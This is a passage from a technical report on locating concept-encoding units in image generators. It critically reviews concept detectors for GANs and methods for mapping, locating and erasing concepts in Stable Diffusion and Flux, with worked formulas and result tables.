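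Gradient maps have an advantage for small regions because the layer's grid does not limit their detail. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, found that matching activations to a segmentation often fails in coarse layers and for regions as small as the eyes. They instead back-propagate from all the pixels of a region together, which takes one pass per region rather than one per cell, and average the absolute results over 10,000 pictures. This method adds up the pixels before taking the absolute value, so a channel that shifts an edge could score near zero because it brightens the pixels on one side and darkens those on the other.

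Wang and colleagues also measured how local single-channel edits are by computing the share of the squared change in the picture that falls inside the target region. For the top StyleSpace channel, the share was 77% for a fringe and 78% for black hair, but only 31% for bushy eyebrows. The vote over 1,000 pictures could not have revealed this, because it counts only the cells with the strongest gradients and leaves out weaker changes elsewhere. Edits could also be incomplete. One channel added a goatee to only part of the chin, because its feature map was active only there. When the researchers changed several channels together and adjusted the feature maps to fill the region, the share for eyebrows rose to 58%.

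## Building and checking the concept detector, 2018–2026

Wang and colleagues needed a program to mark the eyebrows before they could measure how far an eyebrow edit spread over the face. Nearly every score in this field depends on such a program, and some of its mistakes matter much more than others.

Suppose a unit's mask covers exactly the trees in every picture, but the detector finds only 80% of the tree area, and a tenth of the detector's mask lies on other things. For every 100 pixels of tree, the detector marks about 89 pixels, 80 of them correctly. The IoU between the unit and the detector is then 80/109, or 0.73, even though the unit's mask is exactly right. Random detector errors lower the scores of all tree units but mostly don't change their ranking. Consistent errors can change it. If the detector always includes the grass under a tree, a unit that is active on both trees and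 grass can outrank the perfect tree unit.

### People against the segmentation network

A segmentation network can detect only the classes that people outlined in its training images, and adding a class requires outlining examples of it and retraining the network. The network in *GAN Dissection* covers most objects in a furnished room but has no classes for abstract shapes.

Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human labels for units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the pictures that activated a unit most, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions, 3,728 in total. The researchers counted a unit as interpretable to people if at least half of its descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". A second group of workers then rated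 both the human and the automatic labels.

| Group of units | Number |
|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 512 |
| Units that people named consistently | 201 |
| Of those 201, units with an automatic label (IoU above 0.05) | 154 |
| Of those 154, units with the same word from both | 104 |
| Of those 154, units whose automatic label most raters accepted | 149 |

A majority of raters accepted each of the 201 human labels, so the five rejected automatic labels presumably belong to the 50 units where the human and automatic labels differed. For most of those 50, the two labels differed only slightly in meaning. The network gave "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa", "curtain" for "window" and "painting" for "picture". Raters may accept "curtain", but someone who wants to remove the windows from a room would look for a different unit.

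The 149 accepted labels are 97% of the 154, but that percentage excludes the 47 units that people could name and the network could not label. The automatic procedure succeeded for 74% of all 201 units. That is close to the 71% in the earlier test on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, so automatic labels did about as well on generated pictures as on photographs.

The test covers only the units that people could name. If this is the same living-room generator whose layer 4 had 245 matching units in the scan, the test left at least 91 of those units' labels unchecked. These labels are probably weaker, since people who looked at the units' strongest activations did not agree on a word for them.

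Some of the 47 misses came from gaps in the list of classes. One unit was consistently active on letterbox bars, the white strips along the top and bottom of some pictures. People recognised the bars, but the network had no class for them, so changing the threshold or using a larger sample would not have produced the right label.

The five labels were rejected for a different reason. In one case, workers wrote "sofa" and the procedure gave "ceiling". The workers had seen the 20 pictures that activated the unit most, which mainly showed sofas. Over the full sample of 1,000 pictures, the unit was active on ceilings more often than on sofas. Each label describes part of the unit's behaviour, just as "horse" and "brown" both described the classifier unit whose label changed with the threshold. The human check therefore tests agreement about the strongest activations, so a low rating doesn't prove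 that the segmentation network marked the wrong pixels.

### Distorted pictures and a realism score

Segmentation networks are trained on real photographs, so their output becomes unreliable on pictures that don't look like photographs. Bau and colleagues saw this in a bedroom generator trained with WGAN-GP, an earlier method for training GANs. Many of its pictures were distorted, and the segmentation network labeled parts of them "sky", "ground" and "building". Some units matched these labels, even though the generator had been trained only on bedrooms.

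To filter out such units, the researchers used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real photographs. It runs both sets through a classifier called Inception and summarises the resulting features of each set by their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together. With g for generated and r for real,

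FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½).

The first term compares the means of the two sets, and the second compares their covariances (Tr sums the diagonal of a matrix). Two sets that match on both score 0, and higher scores are worse.

FID normally scores a whole generator. To score a single unit, Bau and colleagues generate 200,000 pictures, keep the 10,000 that activate the unit most, and compare these with 50,000 real photographs. If a unit is active on fireplaces, its 10,000 pictures will contain too many fireplaces, which raises (worsens) its FID even if every picture is flawless. Most units still scored well, and a few scored noticeably worse.

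For the WGAN-GP bedrooms, ignoring every unit with an FID of 55 or higher removed the spurious labels for sky, ground and buildings. The right cut-off depends on the training photographs. The filter drops units that draw beds badly along with units that draw nothing recognisable. It also removes only units, so the distorted pictures stay in the sample and can still affect the scores of the remaining units. Removing the worst pictures before the scan would address this.

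### Artefacts, a concept with no segmentation network

Sometimes the concept of interest is an artefact, a blotch or warped shape that makes a generated picture look wrong. The segmentation network has no class for artefacts, but people spot them easily, so Bau and colleagues looked for them by eye. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, they viewed the ten pictures that activated it most, out of a sample of 1,000, and flagged the unit if those pictures had noticeable artefacts. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes.

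The FID of each unit can partly replace this inspection. Of the 20 units with the worst FID, ten were also among the 20 flagged by hand, whereas two random selections of 20 from 512 would share fewer than one unit on average. Selecting by FID still misses half of the units flagged by hand and includes ten that were not flagged.

The researchers then set the 20 hand-picked units to zero, which lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 random units had almost no effect. They calculated these figures on 10,000 pictures chosen because they strongly activated the artefact units. These pictures were the most likely to have artefacts, so an average picture would improve less. When people compared the repaired pictures with the originals, they judged the repaired ones more realistic 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% when random units were zeroed. Zeroing the 20 units with the worst FID also repaired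 pictures.

This is a useful precedent for concepts that are easy to see but hard to outline, because nobody had to draw a mask or train a detector, and the ablation independently tested the choice of units. However, the labour grows with the number of units. One layer of 512 units took ten minutes, and at that pace the largest networks discussed below would take about 200 hours.

### Scoring any phrase with an image-text model

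A second kind of detector accepts any phrase the researcher types. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with their captions, converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions when the phrase fits the image. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is a score for how well the phrase fits.

CLIP-Dissect (2023), by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, uses CLIP to label the units of recognition networks. It runs a large set of images through the network and records how active each unit is on each image. CLIP scores the same images against every phrase on a list, which can be extended just by typing in more phrases. CLIP-Dissect then labels each unit with the phrase whose scores best follow the unit's activations across the images.

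Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, compared such methods on ResNet-50. Each unit in a classifier's last layer stands for a known class, so they could measure how similar each label was to the class name. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.79 out of 1 and Network Dissection 0.71. For the second-to-last layer, they generated pictures of each label and measured how often the unit responded strongly. The average rate was 45% for Network Dissection's labels and between 55% and 58% for CLIP-Dissect's, depending on the list of phrases used. Dropping the need for outlines evidently did not make the labels worse on these tests, though almost half of the pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels still did not activate the unit strongly.

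SigLIP, a similar model from Google, can also serve as the yardstick. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, score image j for a phrase t as

u_j = σ(cos(φ(x_j), φ(t))),

where φ is SigLIP's list of numbers for the image or the phrase, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−y)), applied here to the cosine. They then compute the correlation between u_j and the unit's activation over a set of images it was not labelled on. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so u_j always falls between 0.27 and 0.73. It orders images by how well they fit the phrase, but no particular value means that the concept is present. Anyone who wants a yes or no has to choose a cut-off by looking at pictures.

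The correlations were modest, even though the tests used 200 of the most active units in each network. For the best phrase each labelling method found, the average across four networks was between 0.23 and 0.28. Either the phrases describe the units only roughly, or a single score for a whole image is a rough measure of the concept. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

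An image-text score of this kind doesn't show where in the image a concept appears. With a segmentation mask, a unit that is active on spider webs gets a low IoU with "spider" because a web covers far more pixels than the spider does. Whole-image scores can't distinguish the two if nearly every web in the collection has a spider on it. One of the features that Bouanani and colleagues labelled was active on spider webs, but other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". Pictures generated from those labels hardly activated it, and the picture that activated it fifth most strongly showed a web with no spider. They report similar confusion between cartons and the cats that sit in them, and between a species of palm and the holiday resorts where it grows.

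Their remedy is to look for pictures that resemble the activating ones but leave the unit quiet. For each of the 30 images that activate a unit most, they find the most similar image on which its activation is below average. If p is CLIP's list of numbers for the activating image and n the one for its look-alike, both scaled to length 1, they use

v = p − γ (p · n) n

in place of p, where p · n is the cosine between them and γ is a number between 0 and 1. This subtracts what the two images have in common. If the look-alikes show insects without webs, the subtraction weakens "insect" and leaves "web". They average v over the image pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and choose the phrase that points in the most similar direction.

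Pictures generated from labels chosen this way activated the units about 6% more strongly, on average, than pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels. But the subtraction can remove too much. For a feature that was active on elephants, the look-alikes were other animals in the same landscape. With γ = 1, the procedure removed so much of "animal" that it chose "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". This risk is greater when the pairs are more similar. In a set of skin photographs, the average cosine between the activating images and their look-alikes was 0.96. Subtracting everything shared by a pair with that cosine removes 0.96², or 92%, of the squared length of p, and the full method did worse than CLIP-Dissect on these photographs.

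All of these tests used classifiers and features of CLIP models, so they don't measure how accurate the labels would be for an image generator. The procedure can be applied directly to a generator, since one can score generated pictures as easily as photographs. However, a generator unit produces a feature map for each picture, and one must first reduce that map to a single number. Averaging over the map favours concepts that fill the picture, while taking the maximum doesn't put small objects at a disadvantage.

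### Segmentation with an open list of words

Open-vocabulary segmentation combines the two previous approaches. It builds on image-text models like CLIP and assigns every pixel to one of the words the user supplies. The resulting masks can go straight into the IoU calculation.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, tested whether these masks are good enough for labelling units. They compared masks from CAT-Seg with human outlines and with masks from Mask2Former, a segmentation network limited to the fixed classes of the COCO photograph collection. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges and gave each range its own label, which could combine up to three concepts. Their IoU values are therefore not comparable with those in earlier sections, but they can be compared across the three kinds of mask.

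| Network and range of activations | Human outlines | Fixed classes | Open list of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classifier, lowest range | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| Scene classifier, highest range | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |
| Bird classifier, highest range | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.077 |

For the scene classifier, the automatic masks did about as well as the human ones. The procedure picks whichever label best fits its own masks, so a higher IoU doesn't mean that the automatic masks were more accurate. The labels are more informative than the IoU. Labels based on human outlines and on CAT-Seg shared 86% of their concepts in the lowest range, but only 56% in the highest range, which matters most for naming a unit.

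Much of the disagreement between the two sets of labels was about wording. One unit was labeled "CD player" using the human outlines and "video player" using CAT-Seg, probably for the same objects. Some disagreements came from plain errors, such as CAT-Seg marking upright tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin consider these errors easy to find by looking at the pictures behind a label. In other cases, neither set of masks had a suitable concept, and the two procedures produced different labels that both fit poorly.

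The bird classifier shows the advantage of choosing which words the detector can use as labels. No suitable human outlines existed for the classifier's photographs, so the human-outline method used photographs of ordinary scenes instead. Its best matches for the classifier's units included "pool table" and "car". The fixed-class network could label units as little more than "bird" or "animal". CAT-Seg, given a list that included species, colours and body parts, produced labels that 100 raters scored at 4.30 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 2.59 for the fixed classes and 1.51 for the human outlines.

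A user can also add missing concepts to the list. One unit of the scene classifier was active on shop fronts, which the original list didn't cover, so its label consisted of words such as "trade name" and "brand". After the researchers added words for shops and shop windows, the procedure chose them and the IoU rose. They point out that the procedure will choose an added word only if it fits the unit better than the others.

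The detector assigns each pixel to the most likely word within a set of alternatives, so the mask for "tree" depends on the other words in the set. If the only choices are "tree", "building" and "sky", a hedge will probably count as a tree. Adding "hedge" shrinks the tree mask and changes the IoU of every tree unit, even though the generator hasn't changed. The full word list is therefore part of the detector, and a score is hard to interpret without it.

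### Another network's unit as the detector

All the detectors described so far need a word or a person's judgement before the search can start. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a way to start without either. If a recognition network already has a unit that is active on dogs' noses, that unit's feature map can replace a nose mask. The search is then for a generator unit that is active in the same places.

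The procedure generates pictures with a GAN, feeds them to the recognition network and stores the feature maps of both. For each pair of units it enlarges the smaller map to the size of the larger. With G for the generator unit's activations, D for the other unit's, and a bar for the average over all pictures and positions, it computes the Pearson correlation

ρ = Σ (G − Ḡ)(D − D̄) / √(Σ (G − Ḡ)² · Σ (D − D̄)²),

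where the sums run over every position in every picture. The correlation is 1 if the two units rise and fall together exactly. If G is 0, 0, 2 and 4 at four positions and D is 10, 10, 20 and 30, then ρ = 1, although the numbers differ greatly in size. Nobody has to choose a threshold, as IoU requires.

Every unit has some best match in the other network, even if nothing there corresponds to it. To remove accidental pairs, the researchers keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. If they compare the generator with several recognition networks, they keep only the generator units that have a partner in all of them. Finally, they merge generator units that closely match each other, since several may represent the same thing.

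They applied this to eight models: three generators, including StyleGAN2, and five recognition networks trained with class labels, captions or no labels. With 1,600 generated pictures, a comparison typically produced around 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that often appears in the hands of the person who caught it, these included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt. The concepts also included outlines, shading and skin tone, which a segmentation network's list of objects would not include.

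A person still has to name each matched pair by looking at the maps, which brings back the problem of confused cues. To check a name, the researchers start the generator from several random inputs and adjust each one until the chosen unit's feature map resembles its partner's map. The resulting pictures share whatever the unit encodes and differ in other ways. In one case the highlighted regions suggested "hat", but the new pictures showed that the unit encoded the colour red.

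Agreement between two networks is good evidence that a unit isn't a quirk of one training run, but weaker evidence of which concept it encodes. Both networks learned from photographs in which spiders often sit on webs, so both could have a unit that responds to the combination rather than to spiders alone.

Some of the same researchers later extended the method to diffusion models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used single-step diffusion transformers, so each unit has one feature map per picture. They matched these units with units in three families of recognition networks: OpenCLIP, which learned from captions, and DINOv2 and Pixio, which learned from images alone. They generated 50,000 pictures, spread evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, resized the two networks' feature maps to the same grid and computed the same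 correlation. They kept a pair only if each unit was the other's single closest match, which was a stricter filter than before.

The networks ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and from 40,000 to 600,000 units. The number of matched pairs R grew with the number of units N as

R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Ten times as many units gave three to five times as many pairs. Larger networks have more shared units, but these are a smaller fraction of the total, so this method finds no counterpart for most units in a large diffusion model.

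Two controls show that the matching itself doesn't produce most of the pairs. Untrained networks had hardly any pairs. When the researchers shuffled one network's activations, so that they compared unrelated positions, the count fell to between 20 and 100. So a few dozen pairs can arise by chance. This has little effect on the total, but it is a reason to check any single pair before relying on it.

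Matched units also seem easier to name. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explained the 20 pictures that activated a unit most. As network size increased, the share of units that passed rose among matched units and fell among the rest. To check its judgments, the researchers had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten further pictures would activate a unit. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its judgments are therefore informative but often wrong, so the trend is more reliable than the result for any single unit.

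In a test relevant to every detector in this section, they matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 twice, first on real photographs and then on diffusion-generated pictures. The generated pictures gave about 93% as many pairs as the photographs, and the two sets of pairs had an IoU-like overlap of roughly 0.8. Recognition networks apparently respond to good generated pictures much as they do to photographs, so the failures on WGAN-GP's distorted bedrooms should be less of a problem with recent generators.

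The choice of recognition network still matters. With DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the number of pairs did not rise steadily with model size. Dravid and colleagues suspect that extra constraints in DINOv3's training changed how it distributes information across its units. A generator unit without a partner in DINOv3 may well have one in another network.

### Choosing and testing a detector for a new concept

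To find the units that generate ivy on church walls, a researcher would first choose a segmentation network with a class for ivy, because it gives masks and needs no list of words. If there is no such network, the next option is open-vocabulary segmentation, since ivy covers a definite part of the picture. An image-text score is better suited to properties of the whole picture, such as fog or evening light. For something that is easier to show than to name, the researcher can inspect units by eye, as with artefacts; match them with another network's units; or use a set of example pictures, as with the style channels of StyleGAN.

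The list of words for the open-vocabulary model should include things it is likely to confuse with ivy, such as "tree", "hedge", "grass" and "moss", as well as "wall". Otherwise the model will have to assign the pixels showing these things to other words on the list, and it may label some of them as ivy.

The next step is to test the detector on pictures from the generator being studied, since its accuracy on photographs may not carry over. This test needs to include both marked and unmarked pictures. Suppose the detector marks ivy in 500 of 10,000 pictures. The researcher looks at 100 of these and finds ivy in 90, which suggests that about 450 of the detections are correct. The researcher then looks at 100 unmarked pictures and finds ivy in two. At that rate, 190 of the 9,500 unmarked pictures would contain ivy, and the detector would be missing about 30% of all pictures with ivy. An estimate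 based on two pictures is very rough, so it is worth checking a larger sample of unmarked pictures. The detector can also mark the wrong pixels in the right pictures. To measure this with IoU, the researcher has to outline the ivy in a few dozen pictures and compare the outlines with the detector's masks.

A detector may also respond to cues that usually accompany the concept. For ivy, these are old stone and greenery in general, which was the worry in the LessWrong dispute over tree units. One can separate a cue from the concept by sorting pictures into four groups: ivy with trees, ivy without trees, trees without ivy, and neither. If the detector marks ivy in many of the pictures that have only trees, it is partly a detector of green leaves. With a text-to-image generator, one can request each group in the prompt, but a GAN without text input produces the groups only by chance, and some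 may be rare. If the generator hardly ever produces ivy without trees, its pictures can't show which of the two a unit encodes.

The same four groups can test a unit once the search has found it. Even with a perfect detector, the search could label a unit for old stone as "ivy", since the unit would also be active on many pictures with ivy. Ji and colleagues test labels for units in classifiers by generating pictures of each candidate label and counting how often the unit responds. For one unit of a ResNet-18, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both seemed plausible from the pictures that activated it most. The unit responded to 26% of the pictures generated for the first label and 98% of those for the second.

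In a text-to-image generator, the prompt influences the units, so a unit might become active because the word "ivy" is in the prompt, whether or not any ivy appears. The researcher should therefore count only pictures in which ivy is visible, and include some whose prompts didn't ask for it.

If the researcher then ablates the units, a second detector trained on different data should measure the effect, because using the same detector to find the units and evaluate their removal biases the result. If the two detectors give different estimates of how much of a concept, such as ivy, was removed, the researcher can resolve the difference by inspecting the images.

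## Locating concepts in diffusion models, 2022–2026

A text-to-image diffusion model generates what the prompt names, so a researcher can run the same network with and without the word "ivy" in the prompt and compare its activations. But the model generates each image over dozens of steps, so each unit has dozens of feature maps to compare.

### From noise to a picture

Most of the work in this section uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models. In training, a separate network first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. Training then mixes the latent z_0 with random noise ε:

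z_t = α_t z_0 + σ_t ε.

The noise level t sets the proportions of latent and noise in the mixture, with α_t close to 1 and σ_t close to 0 when there is little noise, and the reverse when there is a lot. The main network receives the mixture, the noise level and the picture's caption, and learns to predict the noise ε. Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise and the procedure removes part of it, and these two steps are usually repeated 30 to 50 times. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

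In the older Stable Diffusion models the main network is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid and its second half enlarges it again, while shortcuts carry activations directly from one half to the other. The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns each word into a vector, from which the layer computes a key m_k and a value v_k for word k. From the image activations at grid position i, it computes a query q_i. The weight of word k at position i is

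A(i, k) = exp(q_i · m_k / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_i · m_j / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all words in the prompt. The layer passes on the average of the values v_k, weighted by A(i, k). If a prompt has three words whose scaled matches with a position are 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A layer has several attention heads that each do this with their own queries, keys and values.

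### What the steps change for the search

A researcher who wants to dissect a diffusion model has to choose one step, average over steps, or treat the whole sequence of activations as the unit's response. Averaging can hide a unit that is active for only a few steps. Researchers face a similar choice when they intervene, because they can turn a unit off at every step or only at some. An early change also alters the input to every later step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in pilot experiments for *What the DAAM* that even minor perturbations produced significantly different pictures. Because two versions of a single picture may differ everywhere, measuring a unit's effect on trees requires comparing the average tree area over many pictures with the unit on and off.

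The unfinished picture is also a poor input for a concept detector. One can estimate the clean latent by rearranging the formula above, with ε̂ for the predicted noise:

ẑ_0 = (z_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t.

Any error in ε̂ is then multiplied by σ_t/α_t. In the original diffusion models α_t² + σ_t² = 1, so this factor is about 4.9 at α_t = 0.2 and about 0.5 at α_t = 0.9. The estimate is therefore much less reliable in the first steps. The alternative is to run the detector on the finished picture and compare its mask with feature maps from earlier steps, but this works only for steps after the objects have reached their final places.

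### Cross-attention maps

The weights A(i, k) already form a map for each word, at every step, without any detector. Tang and colleagues introduced a way to combine them, which they call DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps). They enlarge each map to the size of the picture and add up the maps from all heads, layers and steps:

D_k(x, y) = Σ A_k(x, y).

To get a mask, they keep every pixel where D_k is at least a set fraction of its highest value in that picture. If the fraction is 0.4 and the map peaks at 50, the mask contains every pixel with a value of at least 20. They chose this approach partly because gradient maps would need a separate backward pass through all the steps for every pixel.

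They tested the masks on Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 100 captions from the COCO photograph collection and 100 versions with the nouns swapped to describe unlikely scenes. They outlined by hand everything in the pictures that matched a countable noun. The scores below are IoUs averaged over pairs of masks, so they aren't comparable with the pooled scores of *GAN Dissection*.

| Source of the masks | Ordinary captions, 80 COCO classes | Ordinary captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 COCO classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
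|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, fraction 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Mask2Former (fixed classes) | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| CLIPSeg (any phrase) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The whole picture | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

DAAM masks are far better than chance, and they still work on scenes that are unlikely to be in the model's training data. A segmentation network that accepts any phrase produces better masks of the finished picture, but DAAM is more useful where such a network can't help, as in the early denoising steps or for words that don't refer to anything with a clear outline. Mechanical Turk workers rated DAAM's maps close to "good" on average for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and closer to "fair" for adverbs and numerals.

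The test used only objects that had appeared in the images. If the prompt includes "ivy" and the model draws none, the map for "ivy" still has a highest value, so the mask marks some region anyway. A DAAM mask can therefore show where a word influenced the image, but not whether its object is there. The weights at each position also sum to 1, so the map for one word depends on the other words in the prompt, as an open-vocabulary segmentation mask depends on its word list.

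Adding up all the maps also discards information. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the steps separate, so one can see two words compete for the same area. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) keeps only the heads most relevant to a concept. To find them, it gives each head one word for each of several visual concepts while the model generates random images, and records which words the head responds to. This is closer to a search for units, but a head's relevance to a word is still only a correlation.

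### Maps for words outside the prompt

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image tokens together, updating both at each layer. In a U-Net the word vectors stay fixed, so one can compute a map for "sky" without putting that word in the prompt. In these transformers the word would have to pass through all the earlier layers, and adding it to the prompt would change the picture.

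Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved this for Flux by adding concept tokens that receive information from the image but send none back. The tokens pass through the same layers as the prompt, with the same weights, and the picture stays as it was. With o_i for a layer's attention output at image position i and o_c for its output for concept c, the map is

φ(i, c) = exp(o_i · o_c) / Σ_j exp(o_i · o_j),

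where the sum runs over all the concepts supplied. They average this over 18 layers.

The maps were tested on real photographs with known outlines. On one set of 4,276 photographs, the method outperformed 11 others. One of these, DAAM on SDXL, a larger U-Net model, had an average IoU of 0.65. The prompt given to Flux in that test listed the concepts. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) instead leaves the prompt empty when it evaluates such maps on a faster version of Flux, so the maps cannot depend on the concept's name being in the prompt. Neither test measures how well the maps fit pictures that Flux generates.

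Another complication in transformers is that some tokens receive a large share of the attention whatever the picture contains. *RefAM* (2025) adds meaningless stop words to absorb the excess attention, then discards their attention maps, which leaves cleaner maps for the words that matter.

### Subtracting the weights that respond to everything

An attention map shows which parts of a picture correspond to a word, but not which parts of the network encode it. In *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to retrain when a user wants to teach it a particular dog or house. They call these parts "concept neurons", but each is a single weight in the matrices that compute the keys and values for cross-attention. A unit, as this report uses the term, depends on many such weights.

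The selection has four steps.

1. A captioning model describes each of the user's pictures, and the text encoder turns the caption into vectors.
2. Each weight gets a score, its absolute size times the strength of the text component that it multiplies. In each row of the matrix, the highest-scoring 30% of weights pass.
3. The base set consists of the weights that pass for every picture of the concept.
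4. The general set consists of the weights that pass for every one of a varied list of prompts. Removing it from the base set leaves the concept's weights.

For example, a weight of −0.5 on a component of strength 4 scores 2.0, while a weight of 0.8 on a component of strength 1 scores 0.8. The images affect the scores only through their captions, so the method finds weights that process the description of a concept. It does not measure activations in the part of the network that generates the image.

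As Liao and colleagues added more prompts, they found that about 53% of the selected weights passed for every one. Without subtraction, this general set would make up over half of any "dog" set. Subtracting it leaves about 5% of the weights in these matrices, or 0.13% of all the model's parameters, which is still roughly a million weights per concept.

To test the selection, they retrained either the selected weights or the same number of random ones. They used CLIP to measure how similar the results were to the user's pictures and to the prompt.

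| Weights retrained | Similarity to the pictures, one concept | Similarity to the prompt, one concept | Similarity to the pictures, several concepts | Similarity to the prompt, several concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 74.9 | 77.0 | 67.2 | 79.2 |
| Random | 73.2 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

Training randomly chosen weights captured the look of the new concepts almost as well as training the selected ones. The selection helped more with following the prompt, which suggests that its main benefit is to avoid disturbing the model's other abilities. These scores also come from the best of 50 images for each prompt. Because the user's dog was new to the model, the experiment shows which weights are good for storing a new concept, not which ones encode a concept already in the model. A direct test would be to zero the weights selected for ordinary dogs and measure how often dogs still appear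 in the images.

The sets for different concepts overlap with an average IoU of 0.24, so two sets of equal size share about 39% of their weights. Two random sets, each with 5% of the weights, would have an IoU of about 0.026. Part of the overlap comes from the scoring rule, because a large weight scores well for any caption. Only 2% of the weights, measured the same way, were shared by all seven concepts in a group.

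### Comparing layers with the prompt on and off

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) borrowed their design from brain imaging, where researchers compare activity during a task with activity at rest. Their method, CeFlune, compares a model's activity on a prompt such as "parachute" with its activity on an empty prompt. It scores whole linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights. Li and colleagues call such a layer a "Unit Neuron", by analogy with a voxel, the small volume of brain tissue that a scanner measures as one point. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 264 of these layers.

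For each layer and each step, they compute a statistic ψ for the layer's output and subtract the same statistic for its input. With h for a list of activations,

ψ(h) = (share of entries that aren't practically zero) × Σ |h_n| / ‖h‖₂.

ψ measures how widely activity spreads over the entries. Four activations of 1 give a ψ of 2, while one activation of 2 and three zeros give 0.25. Multiplying all the activations by ten changes neither result, so ψ does not depend on how strongly a layer is active.

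The responses across the steps form one curve for "parachute" and another for the empty prompt, each averaged over the same 60 random starting points. CeFlune then uses a Spearman test to compare how the steps rank on the two curves. It selects a layer if the correlation is not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.05), which with 50 steps means a correlation between about −0.28 and 0.28. If fewer than two layers qualify, it adds those with a significant negative correlation.

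This rule can miss an obvious response. Suppose a layer's values at four steps are 1, 2, 3 and 4 under the empty prompt and 5, 6, 7 and 8 under "parachute". The prompt raises the response at every step, but the order is the same, so the correlation is 1 and the layer is not selected. Researchers using brain scans look for this kind of difference in level. Comparing with an empty prompt also can't separate layers that respond to parachutes from layers that respond to any text. Liao and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the general set.

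CeFlune selected six layers for "parachute", containing 11.2 million weights (about 1% of the model), and six for "church". Li and colleagues then retrained the selected layers to stop the model from drawing the concept while keeping its other outputs the same. They averaged the results over six concepts: four kinds of object, one artist's style and nudity. They used detectors to check whether each concept had disappeared, and the CLIP score to measure how well images generated from 200 ordinary captions matched those captions.

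| Change to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Pictures without the concept | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| Retrain the selected layers | 96.8% | 24.57 |
| Retrain the same number of random layers | 67.1% | 25.09 |
| Retrain random layers with about as many weights | 74.5% | 25.16 |
| Set the selected layers' weights to zero | 87.5% | 21.47 |
| Replace the selected layers' outputs with those for the empty prompt | 83.3% | 17.45 |

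The selected layers are clearly better places to intervene than random ones, but retraining random layers still removed most of the concepts, so much of the effect comes from the training. The last two rows are closer to the ablations in GANs, and they are evidence against these layers being specific to a concept. Zeroing the layers damaged pictures unrelated to the concept. Replacing their outputs with those for an empty prompt damaged these pictures even more, either because the layers carry information about many prompts or because the substituted outputs clash with the rest of the network. One method in the same comparison, which wiped out every unrelated object tested, scored about 14. There was no test of zeroing random layers, so it isn't clear how much of the 87.5% depends on which layers were selected.

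Li and colleagues also located layers for 40 concepts in seven categories. The building concepts shared many layers, and some pairs of concepts from different categories had an overlap of 0.71, measured like IoU, which is the overlap between two sets of six layers that share five. The selected layers also depend on the random starting points. With one starting point, the set for "parachute" had an average overlap of 0.20 with the final set. With 50, the average was 0.83, but those 50 were among the 60 used to produce the final set, so two independent runs would probably overlap less.

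ConceptPrune, which Ruchika Chavhan and colleagues published in 2024, works at a finer scale and ablates concepts more cleanly. It compares how much single weights contribute with and without the concept in the prompt, then sets selected weights to zero. In Li and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing about a million weights for "parachute" raised the share of pictures without a parachute from 23.5% to 93.5%. The average share without the target concept was 88.2% over all six concepts, and the score on ordinary captions barely changed, at 25.56. These results are the best evidence in the comparison that a small part of a diffusion model matters much more for one concept than for the rest.

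### Related concepts share activations

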